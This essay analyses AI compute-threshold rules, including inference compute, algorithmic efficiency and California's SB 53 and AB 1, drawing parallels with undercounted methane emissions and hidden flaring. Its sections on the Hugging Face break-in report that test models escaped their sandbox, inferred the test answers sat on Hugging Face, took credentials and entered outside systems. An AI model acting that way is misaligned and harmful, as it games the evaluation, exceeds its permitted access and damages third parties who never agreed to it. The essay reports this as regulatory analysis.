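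The opposing argument relies on recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act. It says the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and do not affect people's rights. This implies that some internal models are covered. A model that helps run a commercial chatbot, or that produced much of its training data, might well be essential to the service. But a recital helps interpret the law and cannot create a duty by itself, so the point remains unsettled.

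In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) concludes that companies cannot assume their in-house models are exempt. The article starts with a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" played the largest confirmed part in the break-in.

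Unlike biomass emissions, excluded in-house models are not meant to be recorded in a second account. Excluding them makes sense only if a model that stays inside a company cannot do much harm outside it, and the July incident shows that this is not always true. California's law applies whether or not a developer releases its model. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

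## Unmeasured methane and unmeasured inference compute

Energy accounts leave out the carbon dioxide from burning wood because lawmakers set it to zero, and they leave out much of the oil and gas industry's methane because nobody measured it. Methane, the main component of natural gas, escapes through leaks and broken equipment, and companies sometimes release it on purpose. AI laws have a gap that looks similar. They count the operations used to train a model but not inference compute, the operations a trained model performs when it answers or acts.

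### How an inventory misses the largest leaks

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) builds the official American estimate largely from lists of equipment. For each type, it multiplies the number in use by an emission factor, then adds up the results:

methane emissions = (valves × factor per valve) + (tanks × factor per tank) + …

The emission factors come from measurements of a sample. A small sample would be good enough if most valves or tanks emitted similar amounts, but methane emissions are extremely uneven.

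| Condition of site | Number of sites | Methane per site (kg an hour) | Total (kg an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 950 | 1 | 950 |
| Minor fault | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Major fault | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| All sites | 1,000 | 3.35 on average | 3,350 |

The ten worst sites emit 60% of the methane. A team that measures 30 sites at random has a 74% chance of missing all ten. If it misses them, it would typically find an average of about 1.4 kilograms per site and estimate the region's total at about 1,400, roughly 40% of the true figure. If the sample included one major fault, the estimate would be near 8,000, more than twice the true figure. These errors would cancel out over many surveys, but an inventory may rely on only one or two, and most single surveys come out too low.

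Other errors don't cancel out. Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* that a team usually needs the operator's permission to measure equipment up close. Operators with clean sites are more likely to agree, and their staff may take more care when they expect visitors. The largest sources, such as a tank venting gas through an open hatch, can also be too dangerous to measure at close range.

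### Measurements from the road and the air

Alvarez and colleagues avoided much of this bias by using measurements taken downwind of whole sites, mostly with little or no warning to the operator. These capture everything a site emits, including from unlisted sources. The researchers scaled the results up to the whole country for 2015 and checked them against aircraft measurements over nine production areas. The two methods' totals differed by 11%, which was within the margin of error.

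| Part of the industry | Site measurements (million tonnes, 2015) | Official inventory (million tonnes, 2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Gathering gas from wells | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Processing | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Transmission and storage | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Total, including smaller items | 13 | 8.1 |

The measured methane total was about 60% above EPA's estimate and equalled 2.3% of US gas production. Over 20 years, that much methane warms the planet about as much as the carbon dioxide from burning the gas. *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites* reports that EPA later lowered its estimate for 2015, which widened the gap to 70%.

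Alvarez and colleagues blame the gap on faults that component surveys rarely catch. Outdated emission factors do not explain it, because rebuilding the production inventory with newer measurements of individual components gave a total within about 10% of EPA's. An aerial infrared survey of some 8,000 production sites found large plumes at about 4% of them, and 90% of the plumes came from storage tanks. The survey never detected a plume from the two largest sources in the official inventory, gas-driven control valves and ordinary equipment leaks. *Super-emitters in natural gas infrastructure are caused by abnormal process conditions* (Zavala-Araiza, Alvarez and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of the Barnett gas field in Texas, had found that adding up component emissions gave only two thirds of the emissions measured at whole sites. Some routine operations also release a lot of gas, but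 they would have to happen more than ten times as often to explain the difference.

Later flights showed that methane emission rates differ widely between regions. Researchers combined about a million aerial site measurements from six American regions, which produced 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas, and used simulations to add the leaks too small for aircraft to detect. Emissions ranged from 0.75% of gas production in one gas-rich region to 9.63% in a fast-growing oil region. The average was about 3%, roughly three times the official national rate. Even a national emission factor that gave the right total would therefore be badly wrong for many regions.

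Part of the difference between regions comes from the measure researchers use. An oil field may produce little gas, so dividing its methane emissions by gas production alone makes the percentage look high. *Methane by the Numbers* (Johnson, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) found this flaw in three of six common methane measures.

The same problems appear outside the United States. *Methane Venting at Cold Heavy Oil Production with Sand (CHOPS) Facilities* (Festa-Bianchet, Tyner and colleagues, 2023) found nearly four times as much venting at heavy oil wells in Saskatchewan as the industry had reported. *Assessing Methane Emissions from Shale Gas Production in China* found that a few very large sources accounted for about 80% of the methane.

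These findings are mainly evidence of error, since the gap would exist even if no rule depended on the figures. Companies may still have been content to leave the error uncorrected.

### Flares that satellites cannot see

Oil wells also bring up gas, which an operator may burn in a flare if piping it away would cost more than the gas is worth. Researchers and the World Bank track flaring with VIIRS, a satellite instrument that detects the heat of open flames. An operator can avoid detection without capturing any gas, either by hiding the flame or by releasing the gas unburned.

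In a *Guardian* investigation, Brown and Last (2024) found that enclosed combustors, which burn gas inside a casing, had begun appearing in countries that had promised to end routine flaring. Tim Doty, a former Texas regulator, told the *Guardian* that "enclosed flaring is still flaring". Journalismfund.eu reports that the two journalists traced dozens of flares that had vanished from the VIIRS database, and found enclosed burners in place of open flares in Britain, Norway, Germany and the United States. In Colorado, the first American state to ban routine flaring, satellite photographs show enclosed flares replacing open ones in the run-up to the 2021 ban, according to CleanTechnica's *Fossil Fuel Companies Build Structures To Hide Methane Flaring From Satellites* (2024).

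Common Dreams reports that the industry promotes the devices as a clean, safe and efficient way to dispose of gas and comply with regulations. The claim has some merit. Even Earthworks, which campaigns against oil and gas pollution, notes that wind and weather can make open flares burn badly or go out. American flares should destroy about 98% of their methane, but measurements from aircraft found an average of 91.1%, because some burned poorly and 3 to 5% were unlit. An enclosed burner that works as designed could therefore cut emissions while making the satellite record less accurate.

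Whether a replacement counts as gaming depends on how well the new burner works and whether the operator would have installed it without the flaring rules. The timing in Colorado suggests the ban mattered. But dozens of flares are a small part of the world's total, so they don't show how much of the reported 3% decline in global flaring between 2021 and 2022 was false.

### From flaring to venting

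Releasing gas unburned is much worse. Over 20 years, a tonne of methane warms the planet as much as 86 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Irakulis-Loitxate, Guanter and colleagues (2022), in *Satellites Detect Abatable Super-Emissions*. Burning a tonne produces about 2.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide. For 100 tonnes of gas that is nearly all methane:

vented: 100 × 86 = 8,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent

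flared at 98% efficiency: (98 × 2.75) + (2 × 86) ≈ 440 tonnes

If a flaring limit led the operator to capture 95 tonnes and vent the other 5, the vented gas alone would be equivalent to 430 tonnes of CO2 over 20 years. Recorded flaring would fall to zero, but the climate would barely benefit over that period.

Calel and Mahdavi looked for such a shift in satellite data on flaring worldwide from 2012 to 2017. Bans had no visible effect on how much gas countries flared, according to The 2035 Initiative's *Regulations are failing to manage methane from oil production*, a summary of their work. Flaring also fell no faster at sites that the Clean Development Mechanism had approved for credits than at sites it had rejected. Where policies seemed to reduce flaring, Calel and Mahdavi found "suggestive evidence" that operators had vented the gas instead. Mahdavi says in UC Santa Barbara's *Sneaky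 Leaks* that apparent success against flaring may be "masking the failure". Benini, in *How to eliminate natural gas flaring & venting*, likewise concludes that regulation leads producers to deliberately vent some gas they would otherwise have flared.

The most detailed evidence comes from western Turkmenistan. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues used several satellites to find 29 very large methane sources active between 2017 and 2020, and 24 of them were unlit flares releasing gas. At least nine had previously burned gas, including three that went out during the study and later began to vent. The volume of gas flared in the fields with these sources fell by more than 90% between 2012 and 2020.

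The researchers think the decline in flaring caused the rise in venting, but they cannot show why operators let the flames go out. Turkmen law bans both continuous venting and flaring, so switching gave a company no legal advantage. Operators may have expected inspectors to notice a flame more easily than an invisible gas. Poor maintenance is another possibility, since two state companies ran all the fields with detected emissions and much of the equipment was old. Satellite images also show similar emissions there as early as 1987, so flaring limits cannot explain all of the venting.

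### Rules and satellites in 2026

In May 2024 EPA strengthened methane reporting rules for the oil and gas industry (EPA, *Methane Emissions Reduction Program and GHGRP Subpart W*), but the United States may now abandon them. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that one industry consultant predicted some companies' reported emissions would rise four to ten times under the new method, while another expected an increase of roughly 16%. Santarsiero obtained documents showing that the industry asked EPA to keep the reporting programme but loosen the new methane requirements. The undercount may have begun as an honest error, but companies that lobby to keep it are defending a figure they have reason to think is too low.

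In September 2025 EPA proposed to suspend reporting for most of the oil and gas industry until the 2034 reporting year. In February 2026 it postponed that decision and only extended the deadline for 2025 data, to 30 October. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* notes that companies must meanwhile track state programmes, some of which are expanding.

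On 27 October EPA (2026) proposed to abolish the Super Emitter Program, under which certified outside monitors can report very large leaks. The agency cites legal concerns and says operators already receive timely information from other sources. The same proposal would let operators burn surplus gas from oil wells at 95% efficiency instead of having to send it to a buyer. EPA expects the package to save $45 billion. Without outside monitors, regulators would depend more on operators to report the rare faults that cause most of the damage.

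The EU's methane regulation, adopted in 2024, moves in the other direction. It requires oil and gas companies in the EU to measure emissions at their sites, repair leaks, and limit venting and flaring. As adopted, it also requires importers to show from January 2027 that their suppliers monitor methane to an equivalent standard. *‘And Not Much More’*, an investigation by the watchdog group Fieldnotes, accuses companies of trying to weaken international standards as well as American ones.

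Satellites can check some company reports, but each misses some emissions. According to Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues, the TROPOMI instrument maps methane worldwide every day but seldom shows which site it came from. Sharper instruments can detect single sources of roughly 100 to 1,000 kilograms an hour, but only in the places they observe. The Sentinel-2 satellites pass over every region within days, but they miss anything below about 1,800 kilograms an hour, even over bright desert. They would not have detected a single fault in the region of 1,000 wells. MethaneSAT, which was meant to measure whole oil and gas regions, stopped responding in June 2025, about 15 months after launch.

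### How a finished model gains ability

A developer can get better results from a trained model without training it further by letting it do more computation on each task. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential methods, in which the model works through a longer series of steps before it answers, from parallel methods, in which it makes many separate attempts and a person or program picks the best or most common result. A team of AI agents can combine both, with many copies of a model working for hours, using tools and passing on results.

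Repeated attempts can turn an unreliable ability into a fairly dependable one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. But the successes are useful only to someone who can recognise them. An attacker knows at once whether a program has broken into a computer, but may need a laboratory to find out whether a recipe for a pathogen works. Repeated attempts should therefore increase the danger of cyberattacks more than the danger of biological weapons.

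Adding the operations performed in use to the earlier formula for training compute gives:

total compute = (6 × parameters × training tokens) + (2 × parameters × tokens processed in use)

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU threshold. Inference has used more compute than training once the model has processed over three times as many tokens in use as in training, or 30 trillion. A service that handles a billion requests a day at 1,000 tokens each would reach that total in a month. These estimates leave out the extra computation each token needs when the text is long, so they understate the compute used for very long reasoning.

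Adding training and inference operations together does not show how much each contributes to a model's ability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model trained with 10^24 operations and a lot of inference matches one trained with 10^26. The researcher Andy Jones measured the trade-off in 2021 for programs that play the board game Hex, and found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much computation during play. At that rate, a program with a hundredth of the training would need about 225 times as much computation for each move to play equally well.

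There is no reason to expect the same rate for language models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a theory that reproduces patterns seen in experiments. In it, accuracy rises with the logarithm of inference compute, so each equal gain takes several times as much compute as the last. The best method also depends on the task and the model. A thousand attempts will not help a model so weak that its chance of success is practically zero.

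### What the laws leave out

Ansari surveyed compute thresholds in September 2026 and found that all of them depend on training compute rather than inference compute. The survey covers only three instruments: the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and a British code that is not law. But the three American state laws follow the same pattern. Inference compute counts only where it feeds back into training, as in reinforcement learning.

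Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to build a highly capable model below a training threshold. Three involve adapting, reusing or enlarging existing models. The fourth is to use unusually large amounts of inference, which requires no additional training.

Nobody knew how much methane was leaking because there were no instruments at the leaks. AI companies, by contrast, usually charge by the token, so they know fairly precisely how much each customer uses, but the law doesn't require them to report it. Developers can't see how much people use models that they download and run on their own machines.

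The closest parallel to the skewed leaks is in how developers test models. An evaluation that gives a model as much time and as many attempts as an ordinary user would is like an emission factor for a normally working valve. It may describe almost all use accurately and still miss the rare user who spends a thousand times as much on one harmful task. The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this by requiring thorough testing, but a government or criminal group might spend more than an evaluator's budget allows.

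### Did developers shift to inference to avoid the rules?

The rise of inference has good explanations unrelated to the law. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point to a shortage of high-quality training data and the growing cost of each further gain from training. Earlier language models were also too weak to benefit much from longer reasoning, and their users expected instant replies. In games, where these obstacles are smaller, developers relied on heavy computation during play long before anyone proposed a compute threshold. IBM's Deep Blue chess computer examined over a hundred million positions a second in the 1990s.

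Inference would also be an expensive way to escape regulation. A developer pays for training once, but for inference every time somebody uses the model. For a popular product, replacing training with inference could soon cost more than complying with the law. The swap makes more sense for a model that a few people use for a few valuable tasks. The large developers have trained models well above 10^25 operations, so their use of inference did not free them from the EU's duties.

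The timing alone is weak evidence that developers moved compute to inference to avoid the thresholds, because reasoning models and compute laws appeared at about the same time. A cluster of models with training totals just below 10^25 or 10^26 would be better evidence. Someone could also compare developers that sell in Europe with those that don't, or see whether training runs grow after a legislature raises its threshold. Internal plans that mention the threshold would be the most direct evidence. Developers seldom publish their training totals, so outsiders cannot yet check even for a cluster. On present evidence, the move to inference looks like drift rather than evasion, because developers had ample reason to make it anyway. If it is drift, regulators have no evasion to punish and can correct the problem only by changing the rules.

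### Whether to count inference

Adding all inference compute to the training total would be the simplest approach, but it would work badly. A small model that a hundred million people use to translate menus could cross the threshold without becoming more dangerous, while a more capable model with few users stayed below it. Developers also cannot know how popular a model will be, so they could not tell before release which duties would apply.

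Counting the compute used on a single task would track the danger more closely, since heavy use by one person matters more than light use by many. But the developer does not fully control that figure either. Ansari distinguishes the developer from the company that runs the model, the user, and anyone who modifies the model or builds tools around it. These are often different parties. A customer can also connect a model to a program that calls it 10,000 times, and each call may look ordinary to the company running the model.

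The strength of this objection depends on how people get access to the model:

| How the model runs | Who can limit inference | Who can count it |
|---|---|---|
| In the developer's own offices | Developer | Developer |
| On the developer's paid service | Developer, through prices and usage limits | Developer, for each account |
| On another company's service | That company | That company |
| On the user's own hardware | User | Usually nobody but the user |

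In the first two cases, the developer can hardly claim not to know. The first deserves particular attention because a developer may run its best model internally with far more compute than it offers to any customer. In the last case, a duty to report inference would be nearly impossible to enforce.

Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. These include identity checks on customers, which cloud companies could extend from large training runs to heavy users of finished models. But Ansari considers the technology adequate for regulation only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None of the twenty would stop a government that was running a model itself. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second assessor checked seven and agreed on five.

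Monitoring inference can also invade privacy. A regulator can learn the size of a training run without learning anything about the public, but a record of individual requests may reveal people's illnesses, business plans or politics. Recording only each account's total compute is less intrusive. In an earlier paper on hardware, Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and flag customers who approach a limit, without looking at their data. This method could miss a user who spreads the work over many accounts or providers, and it would flag many harmless customers, such as a laboratory screening drugs.

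A more modest change would leave the training threshold alone and require developers to report test results at several levels of inference compute, including one far above normal use. Developers could do this without predicting what users will do, just as a boiler maker can measure the fuel burned per hour without knowing how long each customer will run the heating. If a model's score on a dangerous task were still rising at the highest level tested, the regulator would know that the result was a minimum. However, only developers already required to test would have to comply, so a model trained just below the threshold could escape unless the European Commission designated it.

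## Intensity targets and the erosion of fixed compute thresholds

Better training algorithms and heavier use of inference both let developers build increasingly capable models below a fixed compute threshold. In carbon policy, governments have long used the reverse arrangement, limiting emissions per unit of output without capping total emissions.

### How intensity can fall while emissions rise

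Emissions intensity is the amount emitted per unit of output:

intensity = emissions ÷ output

An intensity target limits emissions per unit of output instead of total emissions. Output normally means inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP) for a country, but it might mean tonnes of cement for a factory.

Suppose a country produces $200 billion of output and emits 100 million tonnes, an intensity of 500 tonnes per million dollars. Over 15 years its output doubles to $400 billion, while its intensity falls by 40% to 300 tonnes per million dollars. The government can truthfully announce a 40% improvement, although emissions have risen by 20% to 120 million tonnes. With a 40% cut in intensity, emissions fall only if output grows by less than two thirds.

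President George W. Bush adopted an intensity target in February 2002, eleven months after rejecting the Kyoto Protocol. The goal was to cut American greenhouse gas intensity by 18% in ten years. The administration itself forecast a 14% fall without new policy, so the target required only four percentage points more. If the economy grew by 3% a year, emissions could rise by about 10% over the decade under the target, compared with 16% under the forecast.

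In fact, American emissions were more than 5% lower in 2012 than in 2002, and intensity had fallen by over 20%. This was mainly because the 2008 financial crisis had cut industrial output and power companies were replacing coal with newly cheap shale gas. The voluntary programmes behind the target contributed little.

### China's targets

In November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen climate summit, China promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 40 to 45% between 2005 and 2020. By the official figures it achieved about 48%. But the economy had grown to about 3.3 times its 2005 size:

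3.3 × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 1.7

Emissions therefore rose by about 70%, and some independent estimates put the increase above 80%.

As with offset credits, the baseline is disputed, because it is hard to say how much of the intensity cut would have happened anyway. Between 1990 and 2005, when China had no carbon target, its economy grew about 4.3-fold and its emissions about 2.4-fold, so intensity fell by more than 40%. On that comparison, the 2009 promise was to continue an existing trend. Some analysts pointed out at the time that American government forecasts already implied a cut of about the size China promised. However, China's intensity had risen just before 2005, as steel and cement production boomed. The government worked to reverse this by closing small, inefficient power stations and factories, and the forecasts assumed that such policies would continue.

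Officials can also improve their result on an intensity target by overstating output. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, an industrial province, admitted that local governments had inflated fiscal and economic figures for several years. They probably did so to win promotion, since officials' careers depended on growth, but the false figures would also have made the province's intensity look lower.

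### Allowances that reward output

China's national carbon market, which opened in 2021, applied the same ratio to individual power stations. It gave each plant free allowances in proportion to the electricity it generated. Suppose the benchmark is 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and an allowance for one tonne costs $10. The table shows how carbon costs change each plant's profit when it generates one more megawatt-hour.

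| Plant | Emissions per megawatt-hour | Allowances tied to output | Fixed number of allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient coal plant | 0.7 tonnes | Gains $1 | Loses $7 |
| Old coal plant | 0.9 tonnes | Loses $1 | Loses $9 |

Under both systems, the efficient plant is $2 better off than the old one, so both encourage efficiency. But when allowances depend on output, the efficient plant earns money from the carbon market by burning more coal. A wind farm outside the scheme earns nothing from that market, so it is $1 worse off than the efficient coal plant for every extra megawatt-hour. With a fixed number of allowances, the wind farm would be $7 better off than the coal plant.

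Governments tie allowances to output for a good reason, to keep production from moving abroad. Intensity targets also suit a country that cannot predict its growth. Suppose a government expects its economy to grow by 40% and sets an absolute limit that lets emissions rise by 10%. Meeting the limit would require a 21% cut in intensity. If the economy instead grows by 80%, the required cut rises to 39%, which might be ruinously expensive. If it grows by only 5%, the limit requires no cut. Something similar happened in Russia and Ukraine, whose economies shrank after 1990, leaving them with the spare Kyoto allowances that undermined Joint Implementation.

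An intensity target avoids the worst of both outcomes, but it can be unexpectedly strict in a recession because emissions usually fall by a smaller percentage than output. In 1999, Argentina proposed a compromise, an emissions limit that would rise with the square root of GDP.

Warming depends on total emissions, however, and uncertain growth becomes a weaker argument for intensity targets as a country gets richer and its growth steadier. China has begun to move towards absolute limits. In September 2025 it announced its first absolute target, to bring net greenhouse gas emissions 7 to 10% below their peak by 2035. It also plans to introduce absolute caps in its carbon market, starting with industries whose emissions have levelled off.

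### The same problem in reverse

A country's emissions depend on two factors, its output and its intensity. An intensity target limits only one of them, and growth in the other can overwhelm it. A model's capability also depends roughly on two factors:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Compute thresholds limit total compute or trigger duties based on it, but they don't account for how much capability each operation produces. Carbon regulators who used intensity targets had the opposite problem, because they controlled emissions per unit of output without limiting total emissions.

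If algorithms become g times as efficient every year, a capability that takes C operations today will take fewer in future:

compute needed after t years = C ÷ g^t

Published estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60. The table applies several values to a model that takes 10^26 operations today, which is the threshold in the three American state laws.

| Yearly gain (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
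|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 12 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe over three years, because it implies that somebody in 2029 could match a leading 2026 model with less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. High rates may describe short periods or particular tests, but they are a poor basis for long extrapolations.

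### Why the estimates differ

The estimates disagree partly because they hold different things constant. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI found that the compute a model needs to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly 2.8 times a year. At the other end of the range, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated in late 2025 that the gain might be around 60 times a year. He tracked the least compute anyone had used to match a test score that once needed a much larger model.

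Test scores reflect improvements that measures of text prediction miss, such as better reinforcement learning. Followers also have an easier task than pioneers because they know the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on text written by a stronger model. But some developers train specifically for popular tests, so a small model may match a large one's score without matching its general ability.

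Gains also depend on the size of the model. In a 2025 study led by Hans Gundlach, small-scale experiments accounted for only a small part of the reported gains in algorithmic efficiency since 2012. Most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the benefit of that switch was much larger at high compute than at low compute. A single value of g therefore cannot be right for every developer.

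A rough check supports the bottom of the range as a minimum. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-V3 appeared 21 months later and used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. The true gain was larger, because DeepSeek-V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on most tests.

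The followers' rate matters more to a regulator worried about a particular dangerous capability, because it determines how soon a developer below the threshold can acquire that capability. The pioneers' rate is more useful for judging whether next year's most advanced models will be above the threshold.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Most estimates of g rely on guesses about training compute, which large developers usually keep secret. On 4 December 2026, however, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude models, according to the Chinese technology news service IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations, some considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

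McCandlish later confirmed that the figure covers all of training, including reinforcement learning and other work after the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026). It does not cover every model, though. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. If any did, Anthropic remains a "frontier developer" under SB 53, but the law would not require it to publish a transparency report for each of its smaller models.

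McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on those algorithms. The disclosure also suggests that some outside estimates of g are too low. If analysts overestimated the compute Anthropic used for recent Claude models, they would have attributed some of the progress from efficiency to extra compute. The error would cancel out only if they had overestimated the compute for older models by as much.

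In November, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. METR calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Under standard scaling laws, each equal drop in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last, so progress should slow. The acceleration therefore suggests that OpenAI's algorithms or training data improved unusually fast. But OpenAI could also have increased its compute sharply, and one cannot separate the two from a loss curve alone.

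Newsom signed SB 53 about 14 months before McCandlish's statement. If g is 3, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations in December 2026 was as capable as one that would have needed 3.6 × 10^26 when the law was signed. If g is 10, the equivalent is about 1.5 × 10^27. The law now excludes models that would have needed compute well above its threshold at signing, although the legislature did not vote for any change.

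### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might look like a direct result of this erosion. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two advanced models with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. According to staff at the California State Assembly, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the link between their isolated test environment and the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then obtained credentials, took over outside computers and entered parts of Hugging Face's working systems.

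Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's government said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That could refer to either the compute threshold that determines which models count as frontier models or the separate definition of which events involving those models a developer must report.

The law defines reportable events narrowly. Loss of control of a frontier model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. So does harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity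 incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) similarly describes a reporting duty that generally depends on injuries or damages. Nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face, so the incident could fall outside the law however much compute the models had used.

McCandlish blamed the compute threshold instead, according to IT之家. That may be right if one of the models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, since no event involving it would then be reportable. But McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot know how much compute its rivals use, and no compute figure has been published that would settle the question.

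The state's own proposals mainly concern the definition of an incident. Governor Newsom commissioned a review of California's AI safety laws, and the state published the report in November. Outside experts advised on it, including the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The headline recommendations Newsom released include broader incident reporting, power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, but they don't mention the compute threshold.

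SB 1047, the bill vetoed in 2024, also used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, told Pho's news site that California should have kept to that earlier draft. SB 1047 counted an event as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody was injured. It could have covered a break-in like this one with the same threshold, provided the models were above it.

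The narrow incident definition is therefore the better-supported explanation, and the compute threshold is a possible second one. But the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, calls it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year met the law's test. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily and has since asked California to require monitoring for such incidents while developers are still training and testing their models.

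### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for models from large developers. On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced a California bill, AB 1, that would lower SB 53's threshold to the same figure, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. The bill would also extend reporting to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, normally within 24 hours, and place evaluators chosen by the state inside the largest developers. Lowering the threshold and extending reporting solve separate problems. A lower threshold would not have made the break-in reportable if developers did not have to report incidents without injuries. Broader reporting rules would still miss models below the threshold.

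Lowering the threshold tenfold is simple and would match the EU's. But a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would also fit below the new threshold after about two years if g is 3, one year if g is 10 and seven months if g is 60, as the last column of the earlier table shows.

The main objection is that a lower threshold would cover harmless models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, says 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In an October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks had criticised a draft federal bill by Anthropic that uses the same number, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

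The hundredfold gap may be accurate for the largest models, but it is misleading for others. McCandlish's disclosure, four days after Sacks's latest remarks, shows that some frontier models took less than a tenth of the 10^27 operations that Sacks treats as typical. The worry about smaller companies is stronger. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, which costs about $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and the price of computing keeps falling. An inexperienced team could spend that much and produce a model far weaker than those anyone can already download.

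How much this matters depends on what the law requires of such a team. AB 1 applies its strongest duties only to "large frontier developers", which spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. A start-up with one $14 million model would avoid those duties but still have to meet the requirements that apply to all frontier developers. A right to argue for an exemption, as in the EU, would also help such a team. A short set of tests could show that a model above the fixed threshold is weak, but no quick procedure brings a strong model under the law once it has fallen below that threshold.

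Companies' interests are a poor guide to which side is right. Strict rules can protect large developers from competition, as the technology executive Darren Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez when discussing OpenAI's requests. But McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26.

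### Reviewing the number every year

SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, the department must consult academics, industry and open-source developers, and take account of thresholds in international standards and federal law.

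The department can only recommend changes to the definition. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust it, but legislators removed that power in 2025 when they narrowed the bill in response to opponents, according to the California State Assembly. A recommendation made in January will therefore usually take until the following January to become law. During that year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60.

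In its review, the department must also keep the definition of a frontier model at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which moves. If the largest training runs grow, that instruction is a reason to raise the compute threshold so that the law continues to cover only the leading developers. But if a certain capability is dangerous whoever has it, the threshold should fall as that capability takes less compute to achieve. Better information will not resolve this conflict. Legislators acknowledged the second concern in the findings of SB 53.

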